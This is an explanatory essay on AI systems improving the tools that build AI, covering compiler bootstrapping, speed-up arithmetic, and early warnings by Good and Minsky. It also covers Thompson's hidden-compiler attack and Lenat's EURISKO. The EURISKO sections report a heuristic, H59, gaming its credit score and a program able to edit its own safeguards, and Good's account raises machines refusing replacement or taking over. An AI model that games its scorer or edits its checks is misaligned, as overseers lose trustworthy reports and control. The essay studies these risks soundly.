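# AI systems that improve the tools used to build AI, and the case for caution

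## Compilers that compile themselves, and the corresponding loop in AI development

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could help build a more capable one, which could then help build a better one still, and that this could continue with little or no human work between rounds. Writers on computing took up the idea in the mid-twentieth century, decades before any machine could attempt it, and several people who wanted such machines also urged caution about building them. Parts of this process are now ordinary engineering. AI systems write code that developers use to train later AI systems, and they speed up the numerical routines that training depends on.

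An AI system's tool chain is all the software and hardware developers use to build it. A self-improvement loop exists when a better tool chain yields a better AI system, and that system improves the tool chain again. The loop may speed up or may soon run out of gains. An older and simpler case, called bootstrapping, helps to show what determines the outcome. Programmers have long used one version of a tool to build the next, and the standard example is the compiler.

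### How a compiler comes to compile itself

A processor executes only machine code, which consists of instructions, encoded as numbers, for moving, adding and comparing small pieces of data. People write programs in more readable languages, and a compiler translates this source code into machine code. An optimising compiler also looks for ways to make the program run faster without changing its results. For instance, if a calculation gives the same answer every time a block of code repeats, the compiler can move it outside the block so that the processor does it only once.

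A compiler is itself a program that must be compiled. No compiler exists yet for a new language, so programmers write the first one in an older language. The first Rust compiler was written in OCaml, according to *What Bootstrapping does*, a chapter in the guide for people who work on Rust. Rickard's *Self-hosted Compilers and Bootstrapped AI* says that Go's compiler began in C. Once the first compiler works, its developers can rewrite it in the new language and use the old version to build the new one. Rust's developers abandoned the OCaml version long ago, and they can now build a modern Rust compiler only with a slightly older one.

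This dependence on the previous version limits what developers can change in one step. *Note compiler snapshots*, an early Rust project note, gives the example of renaming the keyword that introduces a function from "fn" to "func". The developers first build a transitional compiler that accepts only the new word, although its own source still uses the old one. They then replace the word throughout the source and build it again with the transitional compiler. Without the intermediate step, no existing compiler could compile the new source.

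### One optimisation, three builds

Suppose developers write new source code, S, for their compiler, and S contains an optimisation that the old compiler, A, lacks. The times below are invented for illustration.

1. A compiles S in 100 seconds and produces B. B contains the logic of the new optimisation, but A generated B's machine code in the old way, so B itself still runs slowly.
2. B compiles S, again in 100 seconds, and produces C. B applies the optimisation to everything it compiles, including this copy of the compiler, so C runs faster.
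3. C compiles S in 80 seconds and produces D.

C and D are identical. B and C were both compiled from S, so they follow the same rules at different speeds and must produce the same output from the same input. Given S, B produces C and C produces D. This assumes that A translated S correctly and that nothing random enters the build. A fourth build would take 80 seconds and produce another copy of D. The process has reached a fixed point, a state that another round leaves unchanged. The developers have a compiler that runs 1.25 times as fast as before, and to get below 80 seconds somebody has to put a new idea into S.

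Real projects follow these steps. Rust's *Bootstrapping the Compiler* says the second build is done "to have all the latest optimizations". GCC, a widely used collection of free compilers, goes through all three by default. *Makefile Targets*, a page of GCC's internals manual, recommends comparing the last two results. A sound compiler should produce the same files however it was itself compiled, so a mismatch points to a fault somewhere in the chain.

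Comparing C and D tests only consistency. They would still match if the new optimisation were useless or slowed programs down. To judge whether a proposed change is an improvement, developers need a scorer, which can be a test, benchmark or program. In this example, timing the compiled programs is enough. In AI development, most of the difficulty is in finding a scorer that people can trust as much.

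In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of self-improving AI, explained why the process stops so early. He pointed out that an optimising compiler must change a program's speed without changing its logic, so applying it to its own source produces a faster compiler with the same ability to find optimisations. He noted an exception for a compiler that might have more possible optimisations to search than it had time to try. A faster copy would try more of them in the same time, so its output would differ from its predecessor's.

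### The parts of an AI tool chain

An AI system depends on more than one tool, and a gain in each has a different effect on the next model.

| Part | What it does | What a gain changes |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Translates a description of the model into instructions for AI chips | Time and cost of training; the model itself should come out the same |
| Kernels | Perform one heavy numerical operation each, such as matrix multiplication | Time and cost, depending on how much of the run those operations occupy |
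| Training code | Feeds data to the model and adjusts the model in response | Time and cost if chips stand idle less often; quality if the model learns more from the same data |
| Test suites | Score proposed changes and finished models | Quality, because the scores determine which changes developers keep |
| Chips | Carry out the arithmetic | Time and cost of every later run, once a manufacturer has produced the new design |

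Several of these gains already exist. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, points to AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent whose discoveries the company used in its own kernels, circuits and data-centre scheduling.

The table also shows where the comparison with compilers weakens. A compiler that compiles itself is both the tool and the product. A faster kernel makes training cheaper but does not make the finished model more capable. The saving benefits the successor only if developers spend it on longer training or more experiments. Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), where he likened a self-optimising compiler to a single bond. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys one bond that pays $500 a year and spends the payments. He now earns $100,500 a year, but his cumulative earnings still rise in a straight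 line. If he had $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvested 80 per cent of the interest, his holding would grow by 4 per cent a year, compounded.

Improvements in a model's quality can feed back into AI development more directly, since a better model may write better kernels and training code. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2008 about whether this feedback is strong enough to keep the loop going.

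### The limit on a partial speed-up

Even a very large improvement to one tool has a limited effect on the whole job. Let the job take one unit of time, and let f be the fraction of that time which a better tool can shorten. If the tool makes this part s times as fast, it now takes f/s. The rest still takes 1 − f. The total speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can become. If kernels account for 60 per cent of a training run and become 1.3 times as fast, the whole run becomes 1.16 times as fast. If AI systems do half of the work in a research project ten times as fast, the project becomes 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI systems would only double its speed. If they do 90 per cent of the work ten times as fast, the project becomes 5.3 times as fast, with a ceiling of 10, and the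 other 10 per cent of the work takes up more than half of the remaining time.

The fraction f is a share of time, which is easy to confuse with other shares, such as the share of code written. Chen and colleagues repeat a report that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026. If writing code took a quarter of a project's time, and Claude did 80 per cent of that work, f would be 0.2. The project could then run at most 1.25 times as fast, however quickly Claude worked, unless something also shortened the experiments, the reviews or the choice of what to try.

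Some of Yudkowsky's readers held that computing hardware was improving itself, since chip capacity was doubling about every eighteen months and chip engineers already used computers. In his essay on bonds, he asked what would happen if engineers at Intel received computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could learn nothing from the design. He guessed that the doubling time would fall only slightly, perhaps to seventeen months. Ten years of doublings make a computer about 100 times as powerful. If such a machine speeds up the work by a factor of only 18/17, or about 6 per cent, the formula gives an f of about 0.06. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no knowledge from inside Intel, and a commenter objected that engineers could not simulate modern chips on much older machines. They disagreed about the size of f, which neither had measured.

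### When a series of gains levels off

The formula for a partial speed-up describes a single improvement. In a loop, each improvement also contributes to the next. Suppose the first round adds 20 per cent to the starting speed and every later round adds k times as much as the round before. After n rounds the total gain is 20 × (1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k) per cent, for any k other than 1. When k is below 1, the total approaches a limit of 20/(1 − k) per cent.

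| k | Gains in the first three rounds (% of starting speed) | Total after ten rounds | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 0, 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 20, 4, 0.8 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 20, 10, 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 20, 18, 16.2 | 130 | 200 |
| 1 | 20, 20, 20 | 200 | none |
| 1.1 | 20, 22, 24.2 | 319 | none |

The ordinary compiler bootstrap belongs in the top row. The next row is Yudkowsky's compiler with a time limit, for which he gave successive totals of 20, 24 and 24.8 per cent, levelling off at 25. He assumed that a compiler which runs 20 per cent longer finds 20 per cent more optimisations, and he called that assumption unrealistic. The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 matter most for AI. The process at 0.9 levels off and the one at 1.1 does not, yet their second rounds differ by only four percentage points, and real measurements of research productivity are rarely that precise.

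A fixed k is a simplification, because research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) replaces it with a ratio that can change over time. The ratio is the amount by which a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, multiplied by the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and integration into a successor, and divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Gains compound while the ratio is above one and fade while it is below. With invented values of 2 for the potential benefit and 1.5 for the hardening rate, the ratio is 0.67 if half of the benefit survives and 1.2 if 90 per cent does. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold by improving its testing and integration, without a more capable model.

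In the basic version of Burtsev's model, extra chips or staff speed up progress without changing the ratio, because they scale both sides of it equally. The speed of progress therefore does not by itself prove whether gains are compounding. In the model, a gain can also multiply by the ratio at most once per development cycle, however much research a laboratory does. At a ratio of 1.2 and with six-month cycles, a gain would take nearly two years to double. If research becomes difficult enough, the ratio falls back below one and the compounding ends.

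Two organisations can also cross the threshold together when neither would alone. For example, if two laboratories each return 0.7 of a gain to themselves and pass 0.4 to the other, their combined ratio is 1.1. Burtsev presents his scenarios as conditional demonstrations rather than forecasts. Evaluations do not yet measure how strongly better AI research tools raise the productivity of later AI development.

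### Loops with people in them and loops without

This arithmetic can also apply when people take part in the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, takes "recursive self-improvement" to cover a research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure, although the term often suggests a single program that rewrites its own code. On this account, what matters is that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making more. The analysis reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that do much of the work of generating, testing and installing successive improvements with limited human direction, and it treats research assistance as insufficient evidence of such a process.

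Chen and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme with two axes. One is what the system improves: its behaviour while in use, its own training, the scorer that judges it, or the research process. The other is how far people have closed the loop, which they define by who validates an improvement.

- With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. An engineer who asks an AI system for a faster kernel, then checks it and decides whether to use it, is working with a tool in this sense.
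- With a human on the loop, tests or other automatic signals score the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to release.
- In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

The compiler bootstrap is near the start of the second axis. The three builds and the comparison can run unattended, but people write and review the changes to S.

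Of the 1,250 papers, 393 concern improvement during use, 340 training, 318 scorers, 139 automated research, and 60 theory, limits and safety. Nearly all of them study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard and people still audit the results. Very few describe closed loops, and even fewer describe closed loops in which the system also rewrites its own standard of improvement. These proportions are rough because the search favoured recent and busy topics, one person classified the papers, and AI companies publish only part of their internal work, which is probably where the loop is most nearly closed.

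The survey also suggests that people remain because developers can remove a reviewer only if they have a scorer that can do the reviewer's job, and scorers vary greatly in reliability. Proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by tests and benchmarks, although a program can pass every test and still be wrong. AI models trained to judge other models' work are weaker, and a model's confidence in its own answer is the weakest signal. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement has worked best where the scorer was strong, though they present this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. In one experiment in the survey, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information per revision fell by 55 per cent, and a single verification step in the third round was enough to restart progress.

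Burtsev uses "closure" differently, to mean the fraction of a potential gain that survives the development process. A laboratory whose staff review AI-generated work quickly and well has high closure in this sense, even though people take part in every round. A fully automated laboratory has low closure if most of its output fails testing.

A-Evolve-Training is the closest published system to a closed loop, according to the survey. Over several weeks and four rounds, it ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model, chose changes to the data and the training recipe, and decided which to keep, without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. People chose the objective and the range of changes it could try.

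## 1959–1984: the first accounts of self-improving machines, and the first warnings

Long before any program could write useful code, people argued that mach self-improvement would accelerate out of control. The best-known version of the argument comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Reviewing a book on calculating machines in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951), he guessed that a machine would probably surpass people intellectually once it could program itself. By the end of the decade, he had also formed a view of what would happen after that.

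### From a good machine to a better one

Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) grew out of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958 and is mostly about the brain and the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Near the end, he wrote that once engineers had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand every problem of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. Good thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and he considered it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

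He also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it neared a "critical size", so people might go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work that simulated intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because the evolution of a human baby had taken billions of years, of which the human form accounted for only a million. He expected a machine equal to the baby to cost many times as much as the lizard, and one equal to a baby Newton to cost a small percentage more than that. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built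 and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

Good considered the possibility that a selfish machine would refuse to design its own replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also wanted the world to end up with only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

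### The argument of 1965

Later writers usually quote Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper on memory and meaning. The argument they quote fills one paragraph and runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
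3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough.

The argument applies only if somebody can build the first machine. Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not refute the rest of his argument, which concerns events after such a machine exists. He was more accurate about the design, expecting a very large artificial neural network that would learn through positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language with ease.

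Designing machines is an intellectual activity, but somebody must also manufacture the parts and test the result. By Amdahl's law, that work would limit how quickly new machines could be produced even if design took no time.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a better designer to an explosion. An ultraintelligent machine designs better than the people who made it, so it should be able to improve on their design, unless they had already come close to the limit of what is possible. This supports one further step, but an explosion requires many steps that do not become too slow or too small.

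### How hard each further step would be

A simple model with invented figures shows what Good had to assume. In it, each machine is 50 per cent faster at design work than the one before, and the first takes 12 months to design its successor. Each new design is also harder than the last, and the time it takes is its difficulty divided by the speed of the machine designing it.

| Rise in difficulty per generation | Months needed for each of the first five designs | Total months |
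|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 | 40 |
| 50% | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 |
| 100% | 12, 16, 21.3, 28.4, 37.9 | 116 |

Every machine in the table designs a better one, as Good said it could. The process speeds up only in the top row. If that row continued forever, an unlimited number of generations would fit into 60 months. This is impossible in practice because manufacturing and testing take time, which the model leaves out. In the bottom row, progress continues but slows down. Good's premises do not determine which row is right because they include no assumption about how quickly difficulty rises.

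Good did offer some reasons to think that the early steps would be easy. B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would produce an ultraintelligent one. This resembles his earlier estimate for the baby Newton, and he derived neither figure from data. Both concern the cost of getting from ordinary human ability to something well beyond it, not how hard it would be for that machine to make the next advance.

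Good also knew of reasons why the steps might get harder. In a note to the 1962 essay, he suggested that a brain with too many neurons might have insuperable organisational problems, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. That would explain why people are not much more intelligent. He preferred other explanations, such as that neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, or that a larger head might make people top-heavy. A machine's designers would not have to fit it inside a head, so this last limit need not apply. Good therefore judged it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling near the human level. An editor of the book containing the essay was more cautious, commenting that some scientific problems might remain unsolved for a very long time even with a very good artificial intelligence.

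### Docile enough to tell us

Good's last step holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He proposed no method of control and left it to the machine to supply one. People would need to trust the machine's advice about how to restrain it, but that advice would be trustworthy only if the machine were already docile. Otherwise, it could give bad advice, and people less intelligent than the machine might not notice.

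A moderately docile machine might still be useful if it suggested precautions that people could check for themselves. Good didn't say how much docility would be enough or how to measure it.

He favoured building the machine soon despite the danger. The paper begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant.

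James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good's argument usually leave out the opening sentence and the condition about docility. Barrat also found that Good had changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, written in the third person, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

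### Recognising an improvement

Good thought the explosion would begin when a machine surpassed people at everything. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set a more specific condition in a September 1966 article, which *Scientific American* excerpted in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one.

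Minsky saw no inherent reason why a machine could not meet these requirements, although programs at the time could improve only much simpler programs. He predicted that once researchers had produced a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". He left open whether people could keep some sort of control, or would want to. Like Good, he did not estimate how fast later improvements would become harder to find, so his forecast of rapid progress depends on the same unstated assumption.

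A scorer has to recognise an improvement, a problem Good had already met in 1959. He defined learning as using experience to improve a procedure for reaching some aim. The method that changes the procedure is itself a procedure, so a machine could learn to improve that as well, and so on upwards. At each level the machine needs a way to tell better from worse. If it is sorting points that fall into clusters, it can calculate how well a proposed classification separates them. Good knew of no such formula for most other things. He suggested that the machine should favour simple explanations, though nobody yet had an adequate measure of simplicity.

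In his 1962 essay he proposed another check. After a machine has sorted objects into classes, it can examine properties it did not use for the sorting. If members of the same class also resemble one another in those properties, the classes are probably useful. Developers apply a related idea today when they test a model on data they kept out of its training. Such a check works only if the system has not already adapted to the test.

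Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, shared these two writers' concern about control. Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), records his worries about machines far more intelligent than people.

### Minsky's afterword to *True Names*

Minsky gave a fuller warning in 1984, in an afterword to *True Names*, Vernor Vinge's story about people who enter a simulated world through a computer network. The afterword exists in two versions, both dated 1 October 1984. *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* includes a note that Minsky considerably revised it for the web. The quotations below come from this version. The other, which Minsky called the "Society of Mind" version, makes the same main points.

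He began by noting that people constantly use things they do not understand. A driver can steer a car without knowing how its engine works, and people can walk and think without knowing how they do either. They manage by using symbols that represent what a thing is for and leave out how it works. An "EXIT" sign is useful even to someone who has never seen that kind of door.

Minsky expected that people would stop programming by writing out each step of a procedure and would instead express their intentions through gestures and examples. Very large programs would interpret these and write the software. This is roughly how many people now ask AI systems for code. Minsky thought the change would free programmers to concentrate on what they wanted, but he also saw serious risks.

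He wrote that "it is always dangerous" to try to escape responsibility for "understanding exactly how our wishes will be realized". In his view, the more methods people leave open to a servant, the more can go wrong, and they may discover too late that the servant has misinterpreted their goals, perhaps maliciously. He gave the examples of Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and *The Monkey's Paw*, in which people get what they ask for and regret it.

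Suppose a developer asks a program to make a compiler faster. The program could find a better way to search for optimisations, or it could remove a check that catches rare errors. If the developer measures only speed, both changes count as successes. A developer who wrote the change by hand would at least know that the check was gone.

Minsky called it self-deception when people tell themselves that they know what they want and merely can't express it clearly. They assume that the mind contains a self with definite wishes, and that the only problem is putting those wishes into words. "Our goals themselves are ambiguous," he wrote, in a sentence that appears only in the revised version. The other text makes the point less directly, saying that people are not made that way "no matter how we may wish we were".

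If he was right, a better language for giving instructions will not fully solve the problem. A developer who wants a faster compiler may never have decided how many rare errors a 10 per cent gain in speed would justify, in which case there is no answer for a program to extract. The developer has to decide, perhaps after seeing examples, and may decide differently next week.

Minsky wrote that "the ultimate risk" would come when people designed goal-achieving programs to make themselves more and more powerful. People would be tempted to do this both for the power and to avoid the effort of working out their own desires. He suggested that someone offered three wishes by a genie would use the first to ask what they wanted most. With machines this powerful, he wrote, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to place their goals ahead of ours.

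This case is worse because it includes the other two. People would rely on methods they did not understand to pursue goals they had not settled, and each improvement would give the program more ways to act on a mistake. A central demand of later work on self-improving AI was that designers settle the goals first.

Minsky's examples of the final danger all come from fiction. One is Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI, recounts that the story's machines are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, so they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. Such stories show how a goal that sounds good can lead to a terrible result, but they aren't evidence of how often this would happen, and Minsky did not argue that an accident was likely. His point about ambiguous goals is stronger, because it depends only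 on what people are like.

Minsky's 1966 requirements for a self-improving program included some understanding of its own problem-solving. In the afterword, he wrote that no one seemed ever to have discovered much about how the mind works by looking inward, and he thought people had almost no understanding of their own problem-solving. He also thought that understanding a mechanism makes it easier to repair and to adapt for new purposes. A program with a good model of itself might therefore have an advantage that its makers lack.

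### What a compiler can pass on

Minsky was concerned with people who do not know exactly what they want. A separate problem is that even people who have written down exactly what they want may not know what their tools add to it.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, published in August 1984. He showed that a compiler can carry behavior that is absent from its source code, so someone could inspect every line of that source and find nothing wrong.

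The usual check on a bootstrap may not reveal such a property. In the earlier example of three builds from the source S, developers compare C with D, but both descend from the old compiler, A. If C and D have the same hidden property, they can still match.

David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling. He published it in 2005 and gave a formal proof in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The test uses a compiler from outside the family. Suppose developers want to check D using T, an independently written compiler for the same language.

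1. T compiles S and produces E. T generates machine code in its own way, so E will usually differ from D byte for byte. If T translates S correctly, however, E follows the rules in S.
2. E compiles S and produces F. F should now have the same machine code as D, because a compiler that follows S generated each of them from S.
3. The developers compare F with D, byte by byte.

Comparing E with D would be useless, because two sound compilers often turn the same source into different machine code. The second compilation removes that difference. If D came from an earlier version with different source code, T first compiles the earlier source, and the resulting compiler then compiles S.

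Wheeler proved that if D and F are identical, and certain assumptions hold, D corresponds to its source code. Developers have to establish those assumptions for themselves. He tried the method on four compilers, including GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and the test exposed the corruption.

- T must compile S correctly and must not introduce the same hidden property. It may have faults elsewhere, provided that they do not affect this job. It can also be slow, since the developers need it only for the test.
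- The build must be repeatable. The developers need the exact source code and settings that produced D, and the same inputs must always give the same file. A date stamped into the file would be enough to make two sound builds differ.
- The computers and programs that carry out the test must be trustworthy. A corrupted comparison program could report a match where none exists.

The developers can gain confidence by repeating the test with other outside compilers. Suppose that each of three compilers has a 1 per cent chance of carrying the same hidden property as D. The probability that all three carry it is one in a million if those chances are independent, but could be as high as one in a hundred if all three inherited their code from one ancestor. The method is therefore most convincing when different people wrote the compilers and built them with different tools.

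A mismatch can occur even if no one has tampered with D. When Wheeler first tested a small C compiler, the files differed because of the compiler's ordinary faults. Developers who find a mismatch know that something needs explaining, but they have to trace the cause of each difference.

A match shows only that D is a faithful translation of S. If S contains a harmful instruction, both D and F will contain it, so people must still read the source. Reading it is worthwhile because a match shows that the program they run corresponds to the code they have read. Developers cannot apply this method directly to a neural network, because no readable source specifies how the network will behave after training. Networks can also pass traits to one another.

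It also does not solve Minsky's problem. Wheeler could compare D with a fixed text, but people have no such text of their wishes. People could give the same request to two independent AI systems and compare the resulting programs. If the programs behaved differently, people would learn that the request was ambiguous but would still have to decide which result they wanted. Even if the programs agreed, both systems might have misunderstood the request in the same way.

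## 1976–2009: early programs that worked on their own rules and code

By the time Minsky published his afterword in 1984, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had built a program that rewrote some of its own rules. In France, Jacques Pitrat was working towards one that would generate all of its own C code. Both men worked in symbolic AI, where people write knowledge as explicit facts and rules rather than training a neural network on examples. Their programs met Minsky's 1966 requirements in a small way, since each kept records of how it solved problems and had some way to score a change.

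### AM runs out of good ideas

Lenat's first program of this kind was AM, the Automated Mathematician, which became his doctoral dissertation in 1976. It explored elementary mathematics without a fixed goal. The journalist George Johnson reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept. Another was to generalize a concept that had few examples.

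AM reached the natural numbers this way, then addition and multiplication. It used a heuristic about inverses to get from multiplication to divisors, and one about extreme cases to get to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

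In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat credited much of AM's early success to Lisp, the programming language he had used. AM worked by editing short pieces of Lisp that tested whether something belonged to a concept. The test for a "set of sets", for example, checks that a thing is a set and that each of its members is also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in that code still gives a meaningful result. Many mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small edit often turned one useful idea into another. As AM continued, its definitions grew to half a page, and edits to them seldom produced anything sensible.

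AM's heuristics were also wrong for its later work, because Lenat had written them for sets and AM was now applying them to numbers. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown wrote that AM was ultimately limited because it couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. When Lenat added some by hand, the share of good concepts rose slightly. He then tried to build a program that could discover heuristics itself.

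### Heuristics that rewrite heuristics

EURISKO stored every concept as a record called a unit, divided into named slots. The unit for a weapon in a game had slots for its type and range, while the unit for a heuristic had slots for the conditions in which it applied and the actions it took. Every unit also had a usefulness score from 0 to 1,000. Because heuristics and weapons had the same format, a heuristic for improving concepts could also work on other heuristics, or on itself.

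Heuristics were a practical subject for a program to research. *The Nature of Heuristics*, an earlier paper in the same series, points out that in most sciences a program cannot carry out its own experiments, but it can record and inspect its own behaviour, and so collect data on which heuristics work.

EURISKO chose a topic, then a task within it, then a heuristic to apply, and reviewed the results at each level. Lenat describes one sequence involving a heuristic called H12.

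1. H12 had a record of frequent use. Another heuristic recommended trying to generalise anything that had succeeded many times, so EURISKO put "generalise H12" on its list of tasks.
2. When the task reached the top of the list, EURISKO checked that the reasons for doing it still held, then collected the heuristics that might help.
3. One of them found that H12's preliminary test, which decided whether H12 might be relevant, joined its conditions with AND. It created a copy with OR in place of AND.
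4. The copy passed the preliminary test much more often than H12, but it proved truly relevant no more often and saved no noticeable time.
5. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. Another prohibited any generalisation of the preliminary test.
6. Most of these prohibitions were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second.

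The cycle therefore produced rules about how to make better rules. Lenat had also hoped to let EURISKO rewrite the code that controlled the cycle. He stored that code as units so the program could change it, but its attempts always produced bugs.

EURISKO once found a bug in a tool it ran on, Lenat's version of Lisp. Lisp has a quick test for whether two things are the same object, and a more thorough one for whether they have the same contents. Following a heuristic, EURISKO proposed running the quick test first inside the thorough one. To Lenat's surprise, this saved time, because a bug made the thorough test slow when the two objects were identical. The bug was fixed immediately. But most of EURISKO's changes to its own code were useless or harmful, and while exploring Lisp it also learned to corrupt basic data that its own environment depended on. Lenat compared large programs to structures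 in an unstable equilibrium, in which almost any random change causes an error.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship has about 50 design parameters and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, far too many combinations to test one by one. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. The game's designers had modelled the problem on a computer and also favoured about 20 large ships.

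EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these into design rules, tested the rules against earlier battles, and used those that passed to guide its next changes. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the opponent had about 20 ships. In the first exchange of fire, EURISKO lost about 15 ships and the opponent lost five. Four exchanges later, the opponent had none left and EURISKO still had more than 40.

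The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although Lenat had never played the game before. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he told Johnson that they announced the final version only about a week in advance. In 1981 that would not have been enough time for EURISKO to settle on a winning fleet, but it could now use what it had learned that year, including a rule for choosing nearly extreme designs. This made its work faster, at least on a closely related problem. It produced a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships and won again.

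Lenat had a large part in both victories. He reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he considered wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. By the time he wrote his paper, EURISKO had spent 1,300 hours on the game, which implies roughly a hundred reviews. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40, and said that neither could have won alone. The program devised all the unusual designs, while he recognised the value of some it had overlooked and caught mistakes that would have wasted much time. He reported no run without his selection that could be used to check this estimate.

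### The heuristic that took the credit

One of the first heuristics EURISKO created, H59, soon had a score of 999, but Lenat and his colleagues could not see what it was doing so well. When they monitored it, they found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it could get credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

Johnson wrote that H59 had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". EURISKO generated many variations and favoured those with high scores, and its scorer relied on a record that the heuristics could edit, so this could happen without any intention to deceive. Lenat found the problem hard to fix because the heuristics could edit any safeguard too. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

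EURISKO also exploited the scoring rules when it designed the winning fleets. Under the Traveller rules, one type of hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100 and did no harm. This would be absurd in a real navy, but Lenat wanted to win the game, and the rules decided who won. In the case of H59, the score did not measure what he wanted. People running such a program have to distinguish exploits that serve their goal from those that don't, and Lenat did so by reading the heuristics himself.

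Another heuristic was that all machine-created heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Lenat called it luck that EURISKO chose this heuristic as one of the first to delete, which solved the problem.

### Why EURISKO stalled

Lenat said the main difficulty was finding a good way to write heuristics down. His first attempts used one slot for all of a heuristic's conditions and another for all its actions, and each could contain more than a page of Lisp. As with AM's later definitions, edits to code this long nearly always made it worse. Over six years he divided the two slots into dozens of specialised ones, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. After that, edits began to produce useful heuristics again. EURISKO could also propose new kinds of slot itself, and needed about one for every seven heuristics it found.

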